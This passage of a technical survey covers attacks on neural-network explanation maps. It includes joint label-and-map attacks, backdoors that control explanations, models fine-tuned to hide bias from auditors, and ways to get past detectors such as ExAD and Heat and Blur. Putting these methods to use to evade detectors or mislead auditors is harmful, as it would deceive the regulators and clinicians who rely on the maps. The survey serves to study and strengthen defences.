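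The images also changed more as the search went on, because the loss doesn't penalise changes to the image. The average input error on ImageNet with VGG-16 rose from 0.010 to 0.033. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical pixel changed by 0.18, or about 46 brightness steps, which people would see. If the pixel values were first rescaled in the usual way for these networks, the change was closer to 10 steps.

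A hospital program that shows its maps to users would give an attacker the maps that AttaXAI needs. A detector such as ExAD would not, as long as it returned only a label or an alarm. The attacker could still try the attack on a similar network and hope that the result carries over.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, reduced the search to one step. Their attack finds the label that the network ranks second for the image, say "cat" for a picture of a dog. It picks the available cat picture that the network classifies most confidently and computes that picture's relevance map. It then blends the most relevant pixel values of the cat picture faintly into the dog picture. The attack has two settings, the share of features it transfers and the weight $\alpha$ of the cat picture in the blend.

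Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on images from 500 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-B16). The table gives results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference inputs. The change in the map is the sum of absolute changes divided by the total of the original map. The baseline is random noise.

| Network | $\alpha$ | Features transferred | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
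|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 80% | 110.6% | 96.4% | 16.76% | 6.92% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34% | 0.06% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.06 | 10% | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 0.46% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 80% | 188.8% | 122.0% | 12.97% | 2.74% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the map about twice as much as noise did at the lower settings. On ResNet-18, it was barely better than noise, and when it transferred only 1% or 5% of the features, it was worse than noise at every value of $\alpha$. The noise also changed the network's confidence less. The ResNet-18 results therefore mainly show that these maps are unstable under almost any disturbance.

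The attack is also cruder than AttaXAI, because it disrupts the map without steering it towards a target. That would be enough to make a detector raise many false alarms, but not to direct a clinician's attention to a chosen spot. Pesce and colleagues did not test LRP.

### Maps that compare images with text

Similar attacks work on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked maps that show how similar each patch of an image is to a given word. Their method, X-Shift, makes selected patches resemble an unrelated word while the image as a whole keeps its label. In one example, the model still labels the image "bench", but the map's highlighted area has moved away from the bench. They say the attack needs no access to the model's parameters, but each step uses the gradient of the loss with respect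 to the image, which usually requires a copy of the model.

The attack changed no label's probability by more than 0.004 on average. On ImageNet, the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack was between 0.45 and 0.55, measured as the number of shared patches divided by the number that appeared in either set, so roughly two-thirds of the top patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the overlap was between 0.73 and 0.87, so most of the top patches stayed the same. Images made to attack one CLIP model also changed the explanation maps of other CLIP models, though less strongly. An attacker without access to the target might therefore be able to use a public model of the same family instead.

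## Fooling the classifier and the explanation together

A joint attack changes an input so that the network gives a wrong label and the relevance map looks the way the attacker wants. A defence based on inspecting relevance maps has to withstand joint attacks because they can get a wrong label past it. An ordinary adversarial example also produces a wrong label, but its map may reveal the attack. A prediction-preserving attack controls the map but leaves the label correct.

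In their survey of attacks on explanations, *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) distinguish two kinds of attack that fool the classifier and the explanation together. An explanation-preserving attack keeps the explanation map close to the original image's, while a "dual" attack replaces it with a different map.

Which version the attacker needs depends on the defence. A doctor checking a skin image may trust the label if the map highlights the lesion, so the attacker wants to leave the map unchanged. ExAD would compare the map of a sandal labelled "shirt" with the maps of real shirts. It would probably flag an unchanged map, so the attacker needs a map typical of shirts. Against Heat and Blur, the harmful changes must remain after the cleaning, for example because the map marks the pixels that contain them.

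A map that resists small changes to the input protects against prediction-preserving attacks, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that it also helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants to change the label without changing the map. Requiring the map to change whenever the label does would instead help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the map. Maps made with the z+ rule hardly depend on the class, so even a static attack may leave them almost unchanged.

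### The ADV² attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, introduced a joint attack called ADV². For an original image $x$, a wrong class $c$ and a target map $R^t$, it looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; -\log f_c(x') + \lambda\,\|R(x') - R^t\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

$f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label, and the second falls as the map approaches the target. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker minimises the sum with projected gradient descent, which requires full access to the classifier and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to run an ordinary attack for about 400 steps before adding the map term.

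They tested ADV² on four kinds of explanation method:

- The gradient map uses the size of the gradient at each pixel.
- CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by the weights of the output layer.
- RTS trains a separate network to predict the map in one pass.
- MASK searches for a small region that lowers the probability of the predicted class when noise replaces it.

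Zhang and colleagues had to adjust the attack for every explanation method except CAM. For the gradient map, they replaced the derivative of the ReLU with a smooth curve, for the same reason that Dombrowski and colleagues used softplus. They also softened the target label, because a fully confident network gives the attacker no gradient to follow. For RTS, they added a term that controls the first part of the map-predicting network. MASK was the hardest because its map is the result of a search. The attack on MASK alternates between updating an estimate of the map and updating the image, and regularly replaces the estimate with the true map.

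The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. ADV² produced the chosen label for 96% to 98% of images when it also attacked MASK's explanations, and for all images when it attacked those of the other three methods. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was at least 98%.

These success rates depend only on the label. To compare the maps, Zhang and colleagues took the area highlighted for both the adversarial and the original image and divided it by the area highlighted for either. This overlap averaged above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. The gradient map had the lowest overlap. They treat 0.5 as the threshold for a plausible map, a rule borrowed from object detection. This is fairly generous, since two areas of equal size reach 0.5 when a third of each lies outside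 the other.

In another test on a skin-disease classifier, the overlap was above 0.62 for all four methods. Zhang and colleagues describe the manipulated maps as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not show the maps to doctors.

Other detectors can catch a joint attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions before and after coarsening the image, detected at least 98% of ADV² images with one of its smoothing filters. Zhang and colleagues then added a third loss term that penalises any difference between those two predictions. Detection with the same filter fell to 16.5% when the attack targeted MASK and to 3.4% when it targeted RTS, while the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before. Adding another detector to a relevance-based one therefore gives little extra protection if the attacker can include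 both in the loss.

Zhang and colleagues say that the attack extends to LRP because LRP and the gradient have essentially equivalent formulations, but they did not test this. The argument is sound for the basic rule, which gives gradient times input in a network without biases. It does not cover the z+ rule, which most of the image defences use. For z+, the evidence is the ExAD test described below.

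### Joint attacks without the model's weights

An attacker may not need full access. In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker can query the target classifier but cannot use its explanation method. The attacker first runs a joint attack on a different network, changing only edges in the image that the explanation map also highlights. A genetic algorithm then starts from the resulting images, repeatedly mixing and mutating them and keeping those that do best against the target classifier.

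They tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with CAM as the explanation method. Images prepared on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-169 in 99% of cases, after 210 queries on average. In the other direction, the attack always succeeded and needed 189 queries. AttaXAI, which must copy a chosen map without using a second network, used up to 50,000 queries.

The maps stayed similar to the originals even though the attacker never saw the target's maps. This is less surprising for CAM than for a detailed map, because CAM maps are coarse and two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to locate the object in the same place. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested no other explanation method.

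### The prediction-interpretation gap

ADV² can produce a wrong label together with a normal map, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a "prediction-interpretation gap". They argue that each explanation method describes only part of what the classifier computes, so an attacker can change the prediction through the part the method leaves out. MASK, for example, ignores the network's internal activations, while CAM uses those activations but ignores how the output responds to changes in the input.

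As evidence, they used ADV² to target combinations of label and map that make no sense. In one experiment, the target map was a rectangle or circle at a random position. The attack still produced the wrong label in 99% to 100% of cases, and the CAM maps were on average 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the gradient map, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attacker had much less control over it. In another experiment, the target was the map of an image from a third class, and the network gave a wrong label while the map belonged to an image of that third class.

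The number of scores in each map may explain part of the difference between the methods. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid, so a CAM map contains only 49 independent values. The attacker has 150,528 inputs to control them with. A gradient map has about as many scores as the image has pixels, which leaves the attacker less freedom.

A small network shows how an attacker can control both the classification and the explanation. Suppose the score for each class is the sum of two neurons, one for the left half of the picture and one for the right. For a photograph with a dog on the left, the "dog" neurons have the values 8 and 2, and the "cat" neurons 6 and 3, so "dog" has the higher score, 10 to 9. Suppose also that the attacker can move each "cat" neuron by up to 3.41, as in the earlier example with 20,000 pixels, without affecting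 the "dog" neurons.

| | "Cat" neurons (left, right) | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | z+ relevance in the left half, winning class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 3 | 9 | 10 | 80% |
| Ordinary attack | 9.41, 6.41 | 15.82 | 10 | 59% |
| Joint attack | 9.41, 2.35 | 11.76 | 10 | 80% |

The label depends on which sum is larger, while the map depends on how the larger sum divides between the two halves, so the attacker can set them separately. Setting both leaves the wrong class with a smaller lead, 1.76 instead of 5.82.

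The map in the last row is correct, since the left neuron does supply 80% of the "cat" score. The attack changes what the network computes, and the map shows that change accurately. A joint attack therefore does not require a gap between classifier and explanation. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can choose the label and the map separately, but they do not show that the maps misdescribe the network.

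Zhang and colleagues also prove that when integrated gradients uses the original image as its reference, a large change in the prediction requires a large total change in attribution, though they acknowledge that this constraint may be loose. The scores for the altered image add up to the change in the prediction, so the sum of their absolute values must be at least as large as that change. But a probability can change by at most 1, and the attack can spread this over 150,528 inputs, which comes to less than 0.000007 for each. LRP's conservation of relevance is a similarly weak check, because it fixes the total of the scores but not how they are distributed across the inputs.

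### Keeping the explanation of a time series

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sequences such as heart recordings. Its attack, TSEF, makes the classifier output a wrong label chosen by the attacker, while the explanation still highlights the part of the signal that supported the correct label.

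They argue that ordinary attacks are badly suited to fooling the classifier and the explanation together. A plausible explanation usually highlights one short stretch of the series, but projected gradient descent changes almost every time step by a small amount. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a single step of this kind also spreads relevance over the whole series, in an amount that grows with the number of time steps and channels outside the target region.

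TSEF therefore restricts the change to a few connected stretches of the signal. It first searches for stretches whose removal would move both the label and the explanation towards the attacker's goal, then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within them. This produces smooth changes in trend or rhythm instead of scattered noise.

The table shows results for a transformer classifier and TimeX++, an explanation method for time series. Each cell gives the share of series that received the chosen wrong label, followed by a score for how well the explanation matched the reference region (1 is a perfect match). The first three datasets are synthetic, and ECG contains heart recordings.

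| Dataset | Projected gradient descent | ADV² | TSEF | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 84.6%, 0.258 | 79.5%, 0.617 | 84.8%, 0.845 | 1.4%, 0.786 |
| SeqComb-UV | 50.2%, 0.465 | 46.8%, 0.533 | 56.8%, 0.577 | 2.7%, 0.471 |
| SeqComb-MV | 74.5%, 0.484 | 73.5%, 0.630 | 78.9%, 0.661 | 9.0%, 0.452 |
| ECG | 94.6%, 0.639 | 93.5%, 0.705 | 95.1%, 0.713 | 9.3%, 0.636 |

On LowVar, the ordinary attack badly disrupts the explanation. TSEF restores it and changes the label at least as often. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that a stable explanation is poor evidence of a trustworthy decision.

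The last column also supports this conclusion, although they do not discuss how. On the other three datasets, the explanation matches the reference about as well under the ordinary attack as under random changes that rarely affect the label. On ECG, the scores are 0.639 and 0.636. Anyone judging the explanation by this score would have had little warning even of a static attack, so an attacker would hardly have needed a joint one. The tests also covered integrated gradients and an earlier version of TimeX++, but not LRP.

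### Transfer between explanation methods

A defender could compute maps with several explanation methods and hope that an attack on one leaves the others' maps abnormal. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took images that ADV² had made for one explanation method and computed their maps with the other three. The table gives the average distance between the maps of the original and altered images on ResNet-50. A small distance means the altered image's map still looks normal.

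| Map computed with | Attack on gradient map | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack on classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Most maps that the attack did not target changed about as much as they did under an attack on the classifier alone. There was some transfer, however, as images made to fool CAM changed the RTS map by only 0.13, compared with 0.22 when the attack targeted the classifier alone. Brama and Grinshpoun say the low transfer makes it harder for attackers who don't know which explanation method a system uses. It hinders attackers who do know less, because they can add a term for each method to the loss.

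### The adaptive test of ExAD

ExAD uses five explanation methods for this reason. Vardhan and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knows the whole system, but they attacked only the version with convolutional detectors.

Their attack has two steps. The attacker starts with an ordinary adversarial image $x'$, say a sandal that the network labels "shirt". The attacker then picks a real shirt at random, checks that the relevant detector accepts its map, and uses that map as the target $R^t$. The final image $x''$ minimises

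$$\|R(x'') - R^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x'') - f(x')\|^2$$

within a limit on the additional change. This is the loss that Dombrowski and colleagues used to manipulate maps, except that the prediction it preserves is already wrong.

The middle column of the table shows how often the image kept its wrong label, as a range over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last column gives ExAD's average detection rate.

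| Explanation method under attack | Wrong label kept | ExAD detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+ rule) | 99.0–99.2% | 90.11% |
| Guided backpropagation | 95.2–97.3% | 91.55% |
| Pattern attribution | 93.7–96.2% | 88.61% |
| Integrated gradients | 82.0–94.0% | 99.67% |
| Gradient times input | 91.5–95.3% | 98.94% |

The attack kept the wrong label most often when it targeted LRP. Attacks on LRP also carried over to related methods. The guided-backpropagation detector caught only 17.82% of these images, although the attacker had not targeted it. LRP and guided backpropagation both discard negative quantities as they work backward through the network, which may be why they fail together. By contrast, when the attacker targeted integrated gradients or gradient times input, the detectors for LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution each still caught more than 85% of the images.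 The ensemble's five detectors therefore seem to provide closer to two independent checks.

The averages hide differences between the datasets. Targeting pattern attribution reduced ExAD's detection rate to 80.67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.50% on Fashion-MNIST.

A 90% detection rate also protects less than it seems to, because the attacker in this test knows the classifier, the explanation methods and the detectors, and can therefore run a private copy of ExAD. The attacker would submit only the images that raise no alarm in that copy, and could retry the others with a different shirt as the target. The test gave each image only one target map, and the attack's loss did not include the detectors' outputs, which the attacker ultimately needs to change.

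Vardhan and colleagues also tried to attack all five methods at once. With one shared target map, the attack could not fool both groups of methods, because a map that looks normal for integrated gradients does not look normal for LRP. They then gave each method its own target and tried to minimise the sum of the five errors, but the sum hardly fell and the graphics card often ran out of memory. They suggest that each method needs its own settings, such as the learning rate, and conclude that attacking several methods together is difficult.

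This failure is not evidence that ExAD is robust, because the experiment stopped too early to show whether a joint attack on all five methods would work. The memory problem has a standard solution. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a program can compute the five gradients separately and add them up, using only enough memory for one method at a time. The attacker could also give each of the five errors its own weight, or start from an image that already fools LRP and its relatives and then work on the other two maps.

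### The adaptive test of Heat and Blur

In their adaptive test, Brama and Grinshpoun tried to confine the attack to the pixels that Heat and Blur restores after blurring. Each round runs a standard attack on the full image, computes the relevance map, and keeps the attack's changes only where the map marks a pixel. If the resulting image does not fool the network, it becomes the starting point for the next round.

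When the size of the change to the image was limited, attempts to fool the classifier and the explanation together succeeded less than 1% of the time. The classifier gave the few successful images labels related to the correct ones, with low confidence. Without a strict limit, the changes were large enough for people to see.

The result mainly shows that it is hard to fool a network by changing 5% of the pixels. If the score is roughly linear and every pixel matters equally, changing 5% of the pixels by 0.031 has the same effect as changing all of them by 0.0016, which is less than half a brightness step. The marked pixels probably matter more than average, but the attacker still leaves the other 95% unchanged.

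An attacker who knows the defence has no reason to accept that restriction. Heat and Blur blurs the other 95% of the pixels but does not delete them. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ reduces a wave that repeats every $L$ pixels to a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$ of its strength. With $\sigma = 1$, a wave keeps 0.7% of its strength if it repeats every 2 pixels and 93% if it repeats every 16. The attacker can therefore use smooth changes in the background.

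The procedure also discards most of the changes found by the standard attack, which are designed to work together across the whole image. An attack limited to the marked pixels from the start might do better.

Most importantly, the attack never tries to influence the map. It recomputes the marked pixels in every round but takes them as given. A stronger test would attack the complete defence. If $M(x')$ is 1 for marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $G_\sigma$ is the blur, the cleaned image is

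$$C(x') = M(x') \odot x' + \big(1 - M(x')\big) \odot G_\sigma x',$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker would minimise the prediction loss for $C(x')$ instead of $x'$. Gradients pass through the blur without difficulty. The marking is harder, because a pixel is either marked or not, but the attacker could replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, much as softplus replaces the ReLU. A second term could then steer the map, as in ADV².

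Brama and Grinshpoun did not try this. They note that ADV² had not been tested on LRP, and mention combining their method with a defence against attacks on the explanation as future work. Dombrowski and colleagues had already shown that small changes can reshape z+ maps, so an attacker could probably at least influence which pixels the program restores.

### Patches that the map does not show

SentiNet and Februus rely on Grad-CAM to locate an adversarial patch or trigger. Subramanya and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can hide a patch from Grad-CAM's map. Noppel and Wressnegger explain that the attacker can do this by penalising high relevance inside the patch while designing it. The patch is still visible in the image and still changes the label, but the map highlights something else.

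Such a patch could make SentiNet cut out the wrong region. Pasting that region onto other images would not change their labels, so SentiNet would not detect the attack. Februus could remove a harmless part of the scene and leave the patch in place. Noppel and Wressnegger name Februus as a defence that attacks on the explanation can bypass.

Vardhan and colleagues expect ExAD to catch these patches anyway. The attack moves relevance away from the patch but does not make the map typical of the wrong class, so the detectors should still flag it as abnormal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and an attacker could add a term that makes the rest of the map look more normal.

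### How to test a defence

Researchers knew about the problem with static tests before most of these defences appeared. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Most of these methods had worked well against attackers who did not try to evade them.

AmI, which Tao and colleagues published in 2018, detects adversarial attacks on face recognition by comparing the original network with a copy whose "witness" neurons are strengthened. An adaptive attacker could fool it by making both networks agree on the same wrong identity, which only requires a second classification term in the loss. Carlini reported in 2019 that even this was unnecessary. Untargeted attacks that took no account of AmI reduced its detection rate to 0%, so the neurons' link to human-understandable features gave no protection against them.

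A convincing test must therefore include both strong static attacks and adaptive ones. The adaptive attack should optimise against the complete defence, including the explanation method, and count as successful only if the final label is wrong. The tester should also try several weights for the terms of the loss and several starting points, since an attack may fail only because of poor settings. ExAD's test met some of these conditions, while the Heat and Blur test met very few.

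Some recent work builds the detector into the attack from the start. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, study how to reuse a detector when the classifier it protects is replaced. Their detector examines the network's internal activations and uses no relevance maps, but they test it with a joint attack of the same general form as ADV²:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{cls}}(x + \delta) - L_{\text{det}}(x + \delta).$$

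The first term is the classifier's loss on the correct label, which the attacker wants to raise. The second is the detector's loss on the label "clean", which the attacker wants to lower. Unlike the attack used to test ExAD, this one targets the detector's decision directly and needs no target map.

Under these attacks, the classifier labelled only 9.0% of images correctly. The detector had an AUC of 0.877, but at its fixed threshold it classified only 70.8% of inputs correctly; guessing would get 50% on an even mix of clean and adversarial images. These figures are much lower than the near-perfect results common in static tests, but they better indicate what a determined attacker could do.

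Even this test may overstate the detector's robustness. Its AUC was 0.836 against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and 0.912 against an attack that takes 100 steps. More steps should help an attacker evade detection, so the 100-step attack probably used them poorly. One possible reason is that the classifier's loss has no upper limit, so the attack can keep increasing the network's confidence in a label that is already wrong instead of evading the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the classifier and detector terms equal weight in every experiment, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

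## Models altered so that their explanations mislead

Most of the defences described so far assume that the attacker can change the input but not the network. SentiNet and Februus allow for a backdoored network, but they still rely on the maps it produces. An attacker who trains or supplies the network can make those maps misleading.

Many organisations use networks that someone else has trained. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes three ways to exploit this. An attacker can publish or sell a manipulated network, break into a company's systems and replace its network, or run a training service that plants hidden behaviour in customers' networks. The altered network must have the architecture the victim expects and be about as accurate as an unaltered one, or the victim will probably reject it.

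Sometimes the attacker is the model's own developer. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer leaves the bias in place and alters the model so that its explanations no longer reveal the bias to a regulator.

### Fine-tuning a network to move its maps

Heo and colleagues took a trained network with weights $w$ and trained it further on a loss with two terms:

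$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}(w).$$

The first term of the loss keeps the predictions accurate, and the second penalises maps that differ from the one the attacker wants. Dombrowski and colleagues used a similar loss to change the pixels of one image. Changing the model's weights affects the maps of all images, including ones the attacker has never seen.

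They tried several versions of the second term. Two have the same aims as the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which are to lower the top pixels' scores or shift the map's centre of mass. A third moves relevance to the border of the picture. A fourth swaps the maps of two classes, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "African elephant" highlights the fire engine.

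The main tests used ImageNet and three networks. For LRP, Heo and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutional layers. They mostly manipulated the LRP map at the last convolutional layer or block because this was easier than manipulating the pixel-level map. They found that the pixel-level map changed too. The table shows how often the manipulation succeeded on 10,000 validation images, followed by the altered network's accuracy on the full validation set.

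| Manipulation of LRP | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 72.4% | –, 76.1% | –, 74.4% |
| Relevance moved to the frame | 87.5%, 71.8% | 83.2%, 73.0% | 26.6%, 72.5% |
| Top pixels lowered | 96.3%, 71.6% | 61.5%, 73.7% | 53.8%, 72.3% |
| Centre of mass shifted | 99.9%, 70.4% | 63.3%, 73.4% | 51.9%, 72.8% |

These manipulations lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. The same three manipulations, applied to Grad-CAM, succeeded on 67% to 99.9% of images and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The success rates depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose by experiment. Swapping two classes' LRP maps worked for about 95% of test images on VGG19 and about a third on ResNet50, but for none on DenseNet121.

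Heo and colleagues tested whether an altered network really uses different pixels, in which case its new maps would be correct. Using a DenseNet121 with altered Grad-CAM maps, they disturbed pixels in order of relevance and measured how much the prediction suffered. Following the order given by the original network's map hurt both networks about equally, while following the altered map did less damage than disturbing pixels at random. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as before, and its map was wrong about them. Heo and colleagues report this check for only one altered network, and not for LRP.

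### Why accurate outputs do not fix the map

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why a network's explanation maps can change while its outputs stay the same. They assume that real data fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Let $D$ be the number of input dimensions and $d$ the number of dimensions of this surface.

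Training and testing use only points on the surface where real data lie, so they determine how the classifier's output $g$ changes along that surface but not away from it. A gradient map includes both kinds of change, and far more directions lead off the surface than along it. An attacker can choose the gradient in the off-surface directions without affecting any output on real data.

To construct such a classifier, choose local coordinates so that $x_1, \dots, x_d$ run along the surface and the remaining coordinates are zero on it. If $h_i^t$ is the attacker's target for direction $i$, define

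$$\tilde{g}(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d, 0, \dots, 0) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h_i^t\, x_i .$$

Every term in the sum is zero on the surface, so the output there stays the same. But the derivative in each off-surface direction is now $h_i^t$. The target may vary from point to point, and a standard technique from geometry joins the local pieces into one smooth function. If all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in these coordinates, the mean squared error between the new map and the target is at most $d/D$, because only $d$ entries can differ and each differs by at most 1.

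Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans using a linear model. Its inputs are gender (1 for men and −1 for women), income and taxes, and everyone pays exactly 40% of their income in tax. The original score is

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}.$$

Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any decision. The new score is

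$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 400.1 \times \text{income} - 1000 \times \text{taxes}.$$

Take a man with a rescaled income of 0.5, who pays 0.2 in tax:

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Altered model | 0.90 | 200.05 | −200.00 | 0.95 |

LRP's basic rule, gradient times input, and integrated gradients from zero all give these contributions for a linear model. Gender's share of their total absolute value drops from 95% to 0.2%. The z+ rule does little better, giving gender about 0.4% of the relevance. It leaves out taxes because their weight is negative.

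The contributions are correct for the altered formula, but they mislead because the two large terms always cancel for real applicants, so gender still decides most cases. An auditor could discover this by changing only the applicant's gender, which lowers the score from 0.95 to −0.85 in both models and reverses the decision. Setting income to zero while leaving taxes at 0.2 would not reveal it, because that creates an impossible applicant and changes the altered model's score by about 200. Methods that remove one feature at a time can therefore mislead in the same way as LRP.

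The general theorem's error bound can be too loose to guarantee that the altered model's explanation map looks like the target map. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, Anders and colleagues approximated the data surface with 30 dimensions, which gives a bound of 30/784, or about 0.038. If the target map gives 5% of the pixels a score of 0.5 and the rest zero, a blank map would have an error of only 0.0125, well within that bound. The theorem also shows only that a suitable function exists, not that training will produce a network that computes it. For LRP, the proof covers the epsilon rule in ReLU networks but not the z+ rule.

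Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks to keep their original outputs but produce an explanation map showing the number 42 for every image. The LRP version used the z+ rule in every layer except the first, as ExAD does. The manipulated maps closely resembled the target on test images too. In the LRP version, accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.97% to 98.95% on MNIST, from 94.72% to 94.68% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92.47% to 92.08% on CIFAR-10. Anyone would notice a "42" on every image, so a real attacker would need a more plausible map. Anders and colleagues also propose repairing the map by removing its off-surface part.

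### Backdoors that control the map

The victim has many chances to notice maps that are wrong for every input. A backdoor is harder to notice because it stays inactive until an input contains its trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) built backdoors that control the explanation, alone or together with the label.

They fine-tuned a trained network on ordinary images and on copies with a trigger, a small white square with a black border. For an image $x$ with training label $y$ and target map $r_x$, the loss is

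$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(R(x), r_x\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two maps. Ordinary images keep their correct labels and their original maps. For images with the trigger, the label and target map depend on the type of attack. A prediction-preserving backdoor changes only the map. The other two types force a wrong label. A dual backdoor adds a map that points the analyst elsewhere, while an explanation-preserving one reproduces the original network's map for the image without the trigger.

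The tests used a ResNet20 with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and three explanation methods: the gradient map, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. The table shows the results from Noppel's 2026 dissertation. The success rate is the share of images from other classes that received the attacker's label once the trigger was added.

| Explanation method | Prediction-preserving: accuracy with trigger | Dual: success rate | Explanation-preserving: success rate | Explanation-preserving: accuracy without trigger |
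|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.3% | 100% | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Relevance-CAM | 88.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 90.9% |

The dual attack in the table aimed for a square-shaped map. The success rates measure only the labels, and control over the maps varied more. Gradient maps consist of scattered points, so it was hard to make them highlight large, continuous areas, and attempts to invert them did not work reliably.

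These tests used LRP only indirectly, through Relevance-CAM, which uses LRP to pass relevance from the output back to a convolutional layer and then weights that layer's feature maps with the result. Noppel and colleagues did not attack ordinary pixel-level LRP maps. A backdoor against those maps would probably work too, since LRP is differentiable and Heo and Anders had each already manipulated such maps without a trigger.

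A backdoor also makes later attacks fast. Noppel estimates that a joint attack on ten images with Grad-CAM takes about 90 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, whereas adding a trigger takes almost no time. One network can also contain several triggers. In one test, four coloured shapes each produced a different map, and accuracy with any of the triggers stayed at about 88% for Relevance-CAM.

The dual attack is especially useful where an analyst checks only a few features. Noppel and colleagues tried it on a detector for malicious Android apps, using ten rare web addresses as the trigger. An attacker can add such addresses to an app without affecting how it works. With the trigger, the detector labelled every malicious app in the test as harmless. The ten most relevant features in its gradient explanation were almost always the ten the attacker had chosen from those most common in harmless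 apps. On apps without the trigger, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.679 before the attack to 0.672 after it.

### Which relevance-based defences fail

The explanation-preserving backdoor defeats defences that look for a trigger in the relevance map. One such defence, SentiNet, cut out a region that largely overlapped the trigger of an ordinary backdoor but had almost no overlap with the trigger of the explanation-preserving one. Noppel trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements to separate images with and without the trigger. At SentiNet's usual threshold, the classifier was 99% accurate for the ordinary backdoor but only 61% to 65% for the explanation-preserving one, where guessing would give 50%.

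Februus failed even more clearly against the explanation-preserving backdoor, which still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. The defence had reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%.

An attacker could use a dual backdoor against ExAD, one that produces a map typical of the wrong class. ExAD also has a more basic weakness if the network has been altered, because its owner trains the detectors on maps from that same network. If the network gives every image nearly the same map, as in the experiments of Anders and colleagues, the detectors will learn to treat that map as normal, and an adversarial image may produce it too. With such a network, Heat and Blur would keep the same area sharp in every image, wherever the object was. These failures are likely but untested, since the published tests of both defences used unaltered networks.

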